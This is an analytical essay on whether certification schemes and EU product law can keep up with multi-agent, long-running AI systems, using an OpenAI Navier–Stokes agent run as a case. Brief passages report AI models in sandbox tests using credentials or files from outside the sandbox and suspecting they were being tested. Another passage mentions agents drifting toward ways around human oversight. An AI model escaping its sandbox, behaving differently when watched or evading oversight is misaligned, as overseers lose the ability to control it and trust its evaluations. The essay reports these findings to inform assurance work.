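# Whether certification standards can keep pace with AI agents that coordinate and run for long periods

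## What a certificate claims, and why coordination and long operation strain it

Certification lets people trust something they cannot examine themselves. An independent body checks a product, service or organisation against published requirements and issues a certificate if the requirements are met. Buyers and regulators can then rely on the certificate instead of repeating the check. This works well for things that stay the same after they are tested, such as a kettle.

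AI agents, programs that use language models to plan and act with little supervision, are harder to certify. They now work in groups and run for days at a time. An agent's behavior can depend on the other agents around it and on what it has stored since anyone last examined it. It is an open question whether certification standards can keep pace with such systems, and people who ask it often mean different things.

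### Who writes, who examines, who checks the examiner

A standards organisation writes the requirements. The best known, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), does not certify anyone. Certification bodies, most of them private, examine applicants and issue certificates under their own names. They are also responsible for those certificates, according to ISO's *How to become a certification body*. An accreditation body, usually a national one, checks that the certification body works to international standards. Accreditation is voluntary in most countries, according to IAF's *What is certification?* (2021), a page from the accreditors' former world association, so certification bodies there can issue certificates without it.

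Certification is one kind of conformity assessment, a term that covers any procedure for showing that something meets its requirements. A company can assess itself and declare the result, or a customer can assess the company, but certification requires a third party independent of both.

The outside auditor has often examined something other than what a reader of the certificate would suppose. Many certificates concern a management system, meaning the policies, objectives and processes an organisation uses to run some part of its work. ISO's *Competency or management system based standards?* (2016) explains that such a certificate covers the management system and "not the organization or its products and services themselves". For AI the relevant standard is ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023. Its auditors check whether a company assesses risks and assigns responsibility for them, and a company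 can pass without any outsider having tested how its AI behaves. To keep certificates from being misread as covering products, ISO's rules for those auditors, ISO/IEC 42006 (2025), require each certificate to state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services.

Product certification examines the product itself, and it is new for agents. One early example, AIUC-1, combines an audit of a company's controls with adversarial testing of its product. This description comes from Moras's *Cursor earns AIUC-1 certification for agent security and reliability*, written on behalf of a company that holds the certificate.

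Every certificate also has a scope and a period of validity. A product certificate covers only the exact system, version, configuration and use that the examiner looked at, not similar ones. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is valid for three years, with a lighter surveillance audit every twelve months, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association. Three years is reasonable for a finding about how a company assigns responsibility, but would be very long for one about how a particular agent behaves.

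### Agents, groups and long runs

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework that Australia's Gradient Institute wrote for the national government, counts a system as an agent only if its language model works in a loop. The model plans a step, acts through its tools, observes what happened and repeats. Other software turns the model's output into actions, gives it tools and memory, and may stop it to wait for a person's approval. Changing any of these parts may change how the agent behaves even if the model stays the same, so the "version" in an agent's certificate has to cover them as well as the model.

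A multi-agent system is two or more agents, at least one of which can affect what another does or knows. An agent can do this through messages or a shared folder. Two office assistants that edit the same calendar are a multi-agent system, even if they never message each other and their owner doesn't think of them as one. Copies of a single design count as separate agents because each works from its own context.

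Long-horizon operation means running for days or longer, with stored memory and few human decisions along the way. The memory matters as much as the duration, because an agent may decide what to do on Thursday mainly from notes it stored on Tuesday. A thermostat runs for years and poses no special problem, because nothing it did earlier changes how it works later.

Coordination and long operation both break assumptions of ordinary software testing. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) lists five such mismatches, two of which bear directly on certification. Testers normally assume that evidence about the parts, plus tests of a limited set of interactions, supports a claim about the whole, but agent failures often arise from the way the planner, memory, tools and other agents work together. Testers also try to establish correctness before release, but an agent's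 behaviour can shift as its memory and workflows change. Of the 262 papers on validating agentic systems that the study classifies, 105 deal mainly with behavioural evaluation and only 14 mainly with whether a result stays valid over time. These counts measure attention rather than quality, but a certification body still has few established methods for testing weeks of operation.

Conventional risk assessment also requires a full list of what the system will do, and nobody can write that list for a general-purpose agent. Reid and colleagues report that this keeps many agent projects from getting past the experimental stage. The usual solution is to restrict the agent until such a list is possible, but this removes much of the reason for using the agent.

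### The 88-hour run

In September 2026 OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about fluid flow that had been open for about 90 years, by running roughly 10,000 agents for about 88 hours. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* reported the result and a dispute over credit. The run is a useful test case because OpenAI described how it worked in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026).

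The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. Staff divided them into groups whose members could message one another, and asked some groups to prove that solutions to the equations always stay smooth and others to prove that they can break down. About 100 agents settled a related question, on fluids without viscosity, in roughly 50 hours. Staff then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that result to build on. Later, staff used Codex, the company's coding tool, to condense each group's most useful ideas and share them among the groups. They also switched the agents to a further-trained version of the model when it became available partway through. The agents sent 2.7 million messages on the way to the solution, an average of eight to nine a second.

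OpenAI's *Trust Portal* lists several certificates for information security and privacy. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) names the products each one covered as of July, among them various editions of ChatGPT, the developer platform and Codex. No internal research model is listed. Codex did take part in the run, but even its audits concern how the company protects data, not whether a summary of one group's ideas might mislead the next group.

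A better certificate would cover the behaviour of the agent itself, but it would have been hard to get in time. OpenAI began training the model on 28 August and had its solution eight days later, on 5 September, while the Cloud Security Alliance estimates that an AIUC-1 assessment takes most organisations four to eight weeks. If an examiner had tested one agent thoroughly on the eve of the run, the certificate would have stopped applying within days, because the agent was by then running on a different version of the model. Even if OpenAI hadn't changed the model, a reader would have learned almost nothing about the run from an accurate certificate, because the examiner would have tested an agent working alone, while the agent in the run was working from other agents' messages and from conclusions that did not exist on the day of the test.

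A certificate for the surroundings would have fared better. OpenAI states that it kept the agents monitored and isolated throughout. An examiner could have checked the isolation beforehand, and the finding would not have lapsed merely because the agents sent more messages or received new instructions. (A more capable model might find a hole that the examiner missed, so it is not a permanent finding either.)

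The run is a limited example. Neither account suggests that the agents did any harm. Staff stepped in several times, and OpenAI does not say how long any single agent ran, so this was long-horizon operation only in a loose sense. The answer could also be trusted without trusting the agents, because another OpenAI model spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Most work has no such check. Reid and colleagues give the example of law, where verifying the output takes a qualified practitioner. Certificates matter most in such work, where a bad result can pass for a good one.

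### Two meanings of "keep pace"

Some people who ask whether standards can keep pace want to know whether committees can revise the requirements as fast as agents change. Others want to know whether an examination can cover behaviour that appears only in groups of agents, or only after a long time.

A standard can be up to date without covering the right things, and the reverse is also possible. A certification body might update its tests every month with the latest attacks, but always run them on one agent, in a fresh session, for an hour. Those tests would never detect a fault that takes three agents or nine days to develop. A standard that required the examiner to test the whole connected system, with its memory, for as long as it will run between checks could go unrevised for ten years and still cover the right things, if anyone knew how to carry out such a test.

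Nobody currently tests groups of agents fully at realistic scale. The number of possible states grows combinatorially with the number of agents, and the same starting point can lead to different outcomes, so each test needs many repetitions. The agents and the links between them may also change after release, which makes it hard even to define the system being tested. Existing methods simplify the problem, and Reid and colleagues see a wide gap between what these tests measure and what happens in deployment. They call for new standards written specifically for multi-agent evaluation.

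Coverage therefore looks like the harder problem, because it cannot be fixed until someone develops the methods. Money and committee time can fix slow revision, which hardly matters for some standards anyway. ISO/IEC 42006, for example, is based on general auditing rules from 2015, and the way to audit a company's management has not changed much since then.

### Who controls the agents

Who governs the system also affects how hard coverage is. Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share.

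- Under singular governance, one organisation runs every agent. An example is an IT help desk where agents sort the tickets and resolve the routine ones.
- Under federated governance, several organisations deploy agents under shared rules, which they have agreed among themselves or which a platform sets. A marketplace where retailers' pricing agents compete is of this type.
- In open environments, agents meet on public infrastructure with no common authority, and the sensible default between them is distrust.

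The three settings differ in how much of the system anyone can submit to an examiner. A single organisation can submit all of it. In a federation, each member sees its own logs but cannot inspect the other members' agents, although the shared rules could require a certificate for entry. In an open setting, no one can apply on behalf of the whole system, so each agent can at best have its own certificate. The Navier–Stokes run took place in the first setting, which is the easiest to examine, but even there a certificate for one agent would have been nearly useless.

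A deployment can also move between settings without its owner doing anything. A company may build a customer-service agent to talk to people and treat the system as entirely its own. Once a customer sends an agent to talk on their behalf, the system includes an agent that the company does not govern. A certificate for "answering customers" would still describe the use, but the examiner never examined the system now in operation.

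Reid and colleagues consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and agent startups, and reported that in mid-2026 "multi-agent coordination by design is rare". Organisations had plenty of agents but were not deliberately connecting them. The main exception was coding, where commercial tools already start worker agents to handle parts of a task in parallel. Some customer-facing systems chained several agents together, but usually only one was active at a time and it passed on all its information, which leaves little room for group effects. The consultations covered a selection of firms, and they describe the result as a snapshot of a fast-moving market.

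The Navier–Stokes run came a few weeks later and involved deliberate coordination on a very large scale. But it took place inside an AI company with an unreleased model. Live Science reports that, by OpenAI's estimate, a similar effort would have cost a customer $15 million. The run is good evidence of what is now possible, but it reveals little about what insurers and retailers do. The August finding probably still describes ordinary firms, which would give standards writers some time, though not necessarily much.

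There are four main views on how certification should handle agents that run for long periods. One is to retest often, on a fixed calendar, so that no certificate gets very old. Another is to reassess when the system changes enough to matter, an idea already in EU law as "substantial modification". A third is to monitor the working system continuously and keep the certificate valid only while measurements stay close to those from the original assessment. The fourth is to stop certifying behaviour and certify only the limits that software outside the agent enforces, whatever the model decides.

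## The case for retesting often

The simplest way to keep a certificate from going out of date is to make it expire soon. An examiner tests the agent on fixed dates, and the certificate lapses if the agent fails or its owner misses a date. Between tests, nobody has to judge whether anything important has changed. AIUC-1, a certification standard for AI agents, works roughly this way. Its publisher, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), ties it to insurance, which the standard's supporters consider the cleverest part of the design.

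### How AIUC-1 works

The standard has 51 requirements in six areas, according to ElevenLabs, a voice-AI company that holds the certificate. Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, a page from another certified company, lists the areas as data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and society. The controls an agent needs depend on what it can do, so an agent that only answers questions needs fewer than one that can issue refunds.

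The vendor first sets the scope of the assessment by picking the agent it wants to certify and describing its tools, its data flows and where it runs. An auditor then collects evidence about the company's controls. BSI does this part for clients, and its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* describes it as an assessment of governance, policies, processes and operational controls. Sensiba, an audit firm with provisional accreditation for AIUC-1, adds that the auditor must review production code, configuration and logs. This improves on reading policies alone, because logs can show that a control described in a policy never runs.

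AIUC itself then runs thousands of simulated attacks to try to make the agent misbehave. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, these tests cover risks including hallucinations (confident false statements), prompt injections (hostile instructions hidden in text that the agent reads), data leakage, unsafe tool calls and harmful outputs. AIUC tests the system in production, so the vendor can't submit a version prepared specially for the test. The last step is the full audit, in which the auditor weighs the evidence and decides whether the agent conforms.

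According to Fin, the certificate is valid for 12 months, and the vendor keeps it only if the agent undergoes technical testing at least every three months. AIUC also revises the standard every quarter. An agent certified in January would need new tests by April, July and October, and a full assessment the following January.

ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard, requires much less between certifications. Its annual surveillance audits consist of document review and meetings and take about a third as long as the original audit, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*. Over three years, an agent certified under AIUC-1 would go through at least twelve rounds of adversarial testing, while a company certified under ISO/IEC 42001 might go through none.

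### Why use a calendar

A fixed retest date works even if nobody notices that something has changed, which is a large advantage over a rule that requires a new test only after a change. Many vendors build their agents on another company's model, and that company may alter the model without telling them. In a submission to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors risks to the financial system, AIUC says the Board was right to include unexpected changes by providers among the risks.

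An agent can also become less safe without changing. Attackers get newer models every few months and can use them to write better attacks. A customer-service agent that resisted every prompt injection in January may be compromised by one in October, even if its model, tools and instructions are the same. A record of changes to the agent would not reveal the problem, but a retest with current attacks might. This seems to be the best argument for retesting on a fixed schedule, and people who would rather reassess only after a change need to answer it.

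Short intervals also limit how long a fault can go unnoticed. Suppose a fault appears at a random moment and every test is certain to catch it. With quarterly tests the average wait is six weeks, against six months with annual ones. If each test catches the fault with probability *p*, and the tests are independent, the average wait for a testing interval *T* is

*T*/2 + *T*(1 − *p*)/*p*.

At *p* = 0.5, the wait comes to four and a half months with quarterly testing and eighteen months with annual testing. So a mediocre test run often can find a fault sooner than a better one run once a year. Retesting doesn't help if the test can never detect the fault, because then *p* is zero and the wait is infinite.

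### How fast agents are improving

Whether three months is short enough depends on how quickly agents and attackers improve. The best-known measure is the time horizon, from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. As METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it pays professionals to attempt a set of tasks and records how long they take. It runs each model six times on every task, fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

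In November 2026 METR reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) found that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. At that pace, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/3.6) in *t* months. The table compares this growth with the certification cycles. Its last column allows for a 10% error in the doubling time, because *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that different assumptions about how long the tasks take humans never changed the doubling time by more than that.

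| Interval | What has that interval | Growth in time horizon | Growth if the doubling time is 10% longer or shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | AIUC-1 retests and revisions | 1.8 times | 1.7 to 1.9 times |
| 12 months | AIUC-1 certificate | 10 times | 8 to 13 times |
| 36 months | ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | about 1,000 times | about 550 to 2,200 times |

ISO also usually needs about three years to bring a standard from first proposal to publication, and the standards meant to support the EU's AI Act have run late. If a committee began listing tests for current agents today and the trend held, the time horizon would be about 27,000 hours, or more than 13 years of full-time human work, by the time the committee published its list. Nobody knows whether the trend will hold for that long, but the table makes a three-year cycle hard to defend for anything that depends on what agents can do.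 Even in the four to eight weeks that an AIUC-1 assessment usually takes, the horizon can grow by 20 to 40%.

METR's experience is further evidence that tests become outdated. In May 2026 it warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few hard tasks. By November it had added tasks that would take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). If specialists whose main work is measuring AI had to extend their tests within about six months, a certification body should expect to do the same.

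### What the growth figures leave out

METR states that a time horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long an agent can act alone. A certifier would want to know the second, and the two are easy to confuse. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people. METR also wouldn't count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because someone could split them up and do them in parallel. By the same logic, a support agent that answers ten-minute queries for six weeks is doing very short tasks. But it is in long-horizon operation, and its memory may be filling up with mistakes that the time horizon doesn't measure.

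Longer tasks aren't necessarily more dangerous, either. An agent can delete a company's database with a single command, while a week-long proof in number theory is harmless. A horizon measured at 50% success is also a poor guide, since a buyer is unlikely to accept an agent that fails half the time. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend, but it would need many more tasks to measure a 99% horizon accurately.

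It is also unclear how much progress a tenfold increase in time horizon represents. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 AI models on 228 tasks without assuming that a task gets harder for AI by the same amount each time the human completion time doubles. Difficulty for AI hardly rose between tasks that take people 2 minutes and those that take 30, and rose steadily elsewhere. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

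AI performance may be improving more slowly on real work than on tests. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons estimated from METR's trend with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's, and OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the trend predicts. In its update, METR also found that models were weaker on work that calls for judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful.

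These problems make the thousandfold figure a poor forecast of how much more dangerous agents will be in three years. They matter less for the case for quarterly testing, which assumes only that agents and attacks will be noticeably different in a few months. Even Naam's critique is compatible with that assumption.

The growth figures are also a better argument for revising tests than for revising requirements. A requirement such as "the agent must not reveal one customer's data to another" will be as sensible in 2030 as it is now, but a test built on 400 specific prompts may be out of date by spring. A standard that names outcomes can therefore last for years while its tests change every quarter. However, this gives each examiner more freedom to decide what counts as a sufficient test, so two examiners may reach different verdicts on the same agent. AIUC-1 partly avoids this because one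 organisation runs all the technical tests.

### Whether the tests reach groups and long runs

Frequency solves the problem of old evidence. Coverage, the harder problem, depends on what the examiner does during each test.

The five risks in the Cloud Security Alliance's list can all appear in one agent during one session. An examiner can look for a data leak or an unsafe tool call without connecting a second agent or waiting until the next week. The list is incomplete, so AIUC may test more than this. But the public descriptions of AIUC-1 by its auditors and certified companies don't establish a requirement to test several agents together or to run a test for days. AIUC knows about the risks from groups of agents, since it named multi-agent interactions and correlated behaviour as risks in its submission to the Financial Stability Board.

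Testing agents separately every quarter does not make up for the lack of tests that run them together. Three agents that fail only when one misreads another's messages can each pass their separate tests four times a year indefinitely. In the formula above, *p* is zero in this case.

Testing in production might help with long operation. A deployed agent may have weeks of stored notes. An examiner who tests it with those notes in place has some chance of finding a problem they have caused, but almost no chance in a fresh session with no memory of earlier work. A standard could require testing with the stored notes in place. This would be a modest improvement, but it is available now and would not require examiners to observe a six-week run.

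AIUC-1 could also cover groups of agents. It does not define "AI agent", which is usually a weakness, but the omission could let a vendor submit a whole team of agents as a single product. AIUC would then have to test the team by attacking it. This would work only where one company controls every agent, and a vendor has little reason to volunteer for a harder test unless buyers or insurers ask for it.

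### Insurance as a check on the tester

Product testers have an old conflict of interest. The vendor pays for the test and wants a pass, and the tester wants the vendor's business next year. Insurance is supposed to discourage lenient testing. AIUC tests an agent, and the results help an insurer decide whether to cover it and at what price. If the tests are too lenient, the insurer pays for the accidents.

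Zeno.FM's *AIUC-1*, a podcast with AIUC's co-founder Rajiv Dattani and an auditor from the firm Schellman, describes the tester as having "skin in the game", with cover arranged through the Lloyd's of London insurance market. Neely (2026) goes further in *AIUC $40m*, arguing that "the premium becomes the audit". On this view, the price of insurance disciplines vendors faster than a framework document can, because an uninsurable agent can't be deployed. AIUC has raised $40 million, which suggests that investors see promise in the idea.

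Pressure from insurers works well when losses are frequent and moderate. If certified support agents keep promising refunds that their companies don't owe, claims will come in within months and the insurer will demand better tests. The pressure is weaker when losses are rare and very large. Neely repeats the worry that a $20 coding agent could cause $200 million of damage. An insurer could go years without seeing such a claim, and in that time a lax test would look as profitable as a rigorous one.

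Groups of agents make this worse. Insurers prefer independent risks, because then only a few customers claim in any one year. A hundred vendors whose agents run on the same model might all claim in the same week. An insurer worried about this can test more strictly, but it can also add an exclusion to the policy, which protects only the insurer. Neely therefore advises buyers to ask what the underwriter has excluded.

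Some harms never become claims, because the person harmed doesn't know about the harm or can't show who is responsible. Some companies also seem to have the certificate without the insurance, since ElevenLabs describes itself as the first voice-AI company to earn the certification "with AI Insurance". If a certified company has no policy, no insurer loses money when the test is bad.

### Objections to AIUC-1

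Under the scheme, the vendor decides what to submit for testing, so a company with twelve agents may certify the safest and put the badge on its home page. Every product certificate has a scope, which a buyer can ask to see. That is good enough for a bank with a procurement department, but less helpful to a small business that sees only the badge, or to an agent that interacts with the certified agent online and cannot check which tools the examiner saw.

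AIUC's multiple roles create a more serious problem. AIUC writes its own standard, accredits the auditors and runs the technical tests, and no outside accreditation body oversees it. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, AIUC's team also helps vendors fix gaps before those tests, so AIUC may end up testing the results of its own advice. Vendors also choose their own auditors from firms that compete for the work.

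One reply is that AIUC runs the technical tests centrally, so a vendor can't shop around for an auditor with easier ones. Another is that AIUC's business depends on insurance, which gives it a reason to keep the tests hard. The first reply deals with competition between auditors by giving one company a great deal of power, and the second relies on insurance to keep that company honest. If the insurance argument is weak for rare disasters and correlated failures, so is the defence of AIUC's independence in those cases. Outside accreditation would be better than either arrangement.

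Some outside involvement has begun. In October 2026 the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) partnered with AIUC on a joint certification for AI systems and agents, as Bramwell reported in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (2026). The certification combines AIUC-1 with SOC 2, the AICPA's established scheme for reports on how service companies protect data, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026). The partnership brings in a profession with its own rules and a reputation to protect, which may improve the audit of controls but doesn't make adversarial tests any more realistic.

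Quarterly retests leave gaps long enough for about 25 runs the length of OpenAI's 88-hour Navier–Stokes effort. An agent could start work the day after a retest, build up nearly three months of memory, do something disastrous and be switched off before the next one. As supporters can point out, the audit of controls partly covers this gap, because the auditor checks that the company keeps logs and can stop the agent, and those controls work all the time. But the technical test gives evidence about only a few days of the quarter.

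Retesting weekly would narrow the gap, but careful evaluation takes time. METR launches about 1,000 runs to measure one model. These runs should take about a day, but broken infrastructure, faulty tasks and checks for cheating stretch the process to at least one or two weeks. Certifiers could automate more of this, and METR is trying to. For now, anyone who wants evidence about what an agent is doing today needs to monitor it at work instead of retesting it.

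### Certificates for a level of autonomy

Passing AIUC-1 does not show how much supervision an agent needs. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), by Feng, McDonald and Zhang, proposes a certificate that would. An independent body would examine an agent and state the highest level of autonomy at which it may operate, given its technical design and operating environment.

They define five levels by the part left to the user:

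1. The user is an operator, who directs the work and calls on the agent for help.
2. The user is a collaborator, who shares the planning and the work with the agent.
3. The user is a consultant, whom the agent asks for expertise and preferences.
4. The user is an approver, whom the agent involves only when it is stuck or an action needs consent.
5. The user is an observer, who can watch the agent and stop it but does not otherwise take part.

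The scale separates autonomy from ability. A very capable agent can sit at the second level because its designer makes it work alongside a person, and a simple one can sit at the fifth. The developer therefore chooses the level, and an examiner can restrict it. The proposal suits long operation well, since the top two levels roughly permit an agent to run for weeks with few human decisions. A buyer with a third-level certificate would know not to leave the agent unattended for long periods.

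An agent with an autonomy certificate would still need retesting. If the vendor swaps the model or adds a payment tool, the old level may be too generous. Groups of agents pose a further problem because one agent's "user" may be another agent. Ten fourth-level agents could spend a month approving each other's requests, all within their certificates, without a person approving anything. Feng, McDonald and Zhang see multi-agent systems as a use for the certificates. For that to work, the certificate would have to require the user to be human, or the examiner would have to assign a level to the whole group.

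### Where public bodies stand

Governments have so far produced plans and deadlines for agents, but no test cycle comparable to AIUC-1's. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 to encourage industry-led standards for agents that are secure and can work with one another. NIST has also planned security "overlays", each adapting its general catalogue of security controls to one kind of AI. DHInsights lists separate overlays for single-agent and multi-agent systems, so NIST at least treats groups of agents as needing their own guidance.

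Like the others, the multi-agent overlay is meant to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of models and the infrastructure around them. Such controls can help stop an intruder from reading or altering messages between agents, but they are not designed to detect when agents that are all working properly lead each other to a bad decision.

The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, is forming a group to work on ways of identifying AI agents and making sure people stay in control of them (Constantin, *UN's digital agency launches an initiative to make AI agents trustworthy*, 2026). Reliable identification would help any certification scheme, because a certificate is useless if nobody can tell which agent holds it.

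The most immediate deadlines come from the White House. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have each agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. By the same date, each company is to announce a timetable for technical controls and form an internal team to monitor model safety. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

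These pledges are voluntary, and Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the underlying accord as "nonbinding". They also fall well short of certification. The timetable sets a date for the companies to hire auditors, but no date for the auditors to finish and no interval for repeating the work. The auditors are due a month before the standards they might audit against, and those standards will be internal. An outside auditor with good access could still learn a lot about how these companies run their agents. But a buyer who wants to know whether an agent has recently passed a test against published requirements will, for now, learn more from a private scheme such as AIUC-1 than from the White House timetable.

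## The case for reassessing when the system changes

A quarterly schedule requires vendors to retest even agents that haven't changed. Under EU product law, by contrast, a manufacturer assesses a product before selling it, and the product needs a new assessment only if someone alters it substantially. This approach has long covered toys, radio equipment and pressure vessels. The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, extends it to software that may keep changing on its own.

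### What the AI Act requires

The Act's strictest requirements cover "high-risk" systems, which include AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, and AI used for any of a list of sensitive purposes. *AI Act*, the European Commission's overview of the law, gives CV-sorting software for recruitment as an example. The purpose matters more than the technology. An agent that screens job applicants has to meet all the high-risk requirements, while an agent built the same way to summarise meetings has only some transparency duties.

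Four parts of the Act govern later changes to a high-risk system. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) explains how the main ones relate to each other.

- Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification. It is a change to a system already on the market or in use that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first conformity assessment. The change must also either affect compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed the system.
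- Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. It exempts changes to a system that continues to learn, if the provider determined them at the first assessment and recorded them in the technical documentation.
- Recital 128, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, treats the modified system as a new one.
- Article 72 requires the provider to keep collecting and analysing information about how the system performs after release.

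Under the Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on EU product rules, a manufacturer doing a new assessment need not repeat tests on anything the change doesn't affect. The duty to assess the system can also move to someone else. A retailer that buys a recruiting system and substantially modifies it legally becomes its provider and must assess it.

For recruitment and most other listed purposes, the provider carries out the assessment itself. Only biometric systems on the list currently involve outside assessment bodies, according to a recital of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July. So the company that decides whether its own change was substantial would also have to pay for the new assessment. A certification scheme could borrow the rule and improve on it by leaving that decision to an independent examiner.

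### Planning changes in advance

The exemption in Article 43(4) lets a provider describe the retraining once, state how far performance may move, and then retrain without a new assessment each time. Otherwise, a system that retrains every month might need twelve assessments a year. Schnurr adds that the changes must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment, so just stating that "the agent will learn from experience" presumably wouldn't qualify.

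The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar arrangement for medical devices that use machine learning, called a predetermined change control plan. According to *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026), the manufacturer specifies the kinds of change it expects to make to the model and supplies a protocol setting out the methods and controls that will keep the device safe and effective through those changes. Quality controls and monitoring of real-world performance accompany the plan.

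For example, the maker of a device that reads chest X-rays might declare that it will retrain the model every quarter on new images from the same types of scanner. The maker would then describe in its protocol where the images come from, which test the new version must pass before release, and how to restore the old version if something goes wrong.

Such a plan specifies what may change and how the maker will carry out and check each change. The FDA reviews the plan before the device goes on sale, whereas the provider of a recruiting agent in the EU would write and approve its own limits.

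Both arrangements suit deliberate changes, such as planned updates, which a company can list in advance. It can't do this for the notes an agent will write to itself, but it can restrict what the notes cover and how far they may shift the agent's decisions.

### A recruiting agent and three kinds of change

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes anticipated adaptation, learning after deployment and emergent drift. For example, a retailer might use an agent to screen applications for shop jobs. The agent reads CVs, ranks the candidates, books interviews and keeps notes from one week to the next.

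Anticipated adaptation is an agent's ordinary flexibility. The recruiting agent chooses between email and the calendar, looks up the job description, and works out during a session that one manager needs weekend staff. If the provider foresaw, tested and documented this behavior and assessed its risks, it is not a substantial modification, even if it varies from day to day.

Learning after deployment changes the model itself. Suppose the provider retrains it on the past year's applications, and the new version ranks older applicants slightly lower. The exemption applies if the provider planned the retraining and the shift stays within the stated limits. Otherwise, Nannini and colleagues consider the change a candidate for a new assessment.

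Emergent drift is a lasting change that nobody decided on. The agent observes that managers seldom interview people who live more than an hour away, records this, and starts to rank those people lower. By June it has stopped recommending anyone from two outlying towns. Nobody has retrained the model, edited its instructions or released an update. Nannini and colleagues consider drift the hardest case. They also count it as drift when agents combine their tools to do things outside the documented use, or develop ways around human oversight.

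An applicant from one of those towns gets the same low ranking whether retraining or a note caused it. But retraining happens on a known date and produces a new version, while the note may leave no record that anyone checks.

Deliberate changes can be hard to classify too. Schnurr works through several changes to a similar recruiting system, which its provider first assessed for entry-level retail jobs.

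| Change to the recruiting system | Is it a substantial modification? |
|---|---|
| The retailer also uses it to judge staff for promotion, and adds staff records and video analysis | Probably, unless the first assessment covered this |
| The retailer extends it to every job it advertises | Unclear, because it affects more people but does the same task |
| The retailer regularly retrains it on the last twelve months of applications | Unclear, because results may shift between demographic groups |
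| The retailer changes the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off, using the vendor's own settings | Unclear, because the risks may change although the code and training data have not |
| The vendor replaces the underlying model with a newer one | Depends on whether the first assessment anticipated it |

Replacing the model is a particularly strong reason to reassess a system, because a new version can behave very differently. Anthropic tested its Claude models in a sandbox (an isolated environment) with some protections deliberately removed. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1% (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026). A certificate based on the older model's behaviour would have greatly overstated how often the newer one did this.

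Suspicion of being tested also appeared more often in the newer model's outputs than in those of other recent Claude models. Anthropic says this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict, so part of the improvement may appear only in tests. Still, nobody could have known the new version was better without testing it, and the next upgrade might be worse.

Reassessing when the system changes works well here because the swap happens on a definite date. A rule tied to the swap would require a test immediately instead of at the end of the quarter. But the agent's provider has to know about the swap, and Schnurr finds that the Act largely doesn't specify how companies should tell one another about modifications.

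The strongest reason to reassess on a fixed schedule is that attacks improve, but better attacks don't trigger the rule on modifications because the agent hasn't changed. The Act relies on monitoring after release and continuing risk management to deal with them. A certification scheme that copied only that rule would miss them.

### The objection from gradual drift

EU product law has trouble with the agent that slowly stops recommending people from outlying towns. Nannini and colleagues call the mismatch "the deepest structural tension in the current regulatory framework". Their argument runs roughly as follows:

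1. The legal test is meant for discrete events, such as a software update.
2. Drift is gradual and involves no such event.
3. Unless someone records the agent's state, nobody can tell drift from ordinary variation.
4. Therefore nobody can measure whether a substantial modification has occurred.

The claim about discrete events fits the Blue Guide better than the AI Act. Under the Blue Guide, a software change is substantial if it meets three conditions: it alters the product's original function, type or performance in a way the first risk assessment did not anticipate; it creates a different hazard or a higher risk; and someone then makes the modified product available or puts it into service. An agent whose behaviour drifts after deployment may never meet the last condition, because nobody supplies it again. Article 3(23) of the AI Act has no such condition, and the change it requires can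 take six months.

Gradual change isn't a problem in itself either. A car tyre wears down a little every day, so the law sets a minimum tread depth, which works because anyone can measure the tread. The objection therefore rests mainly on the claim about telling drift from variation.

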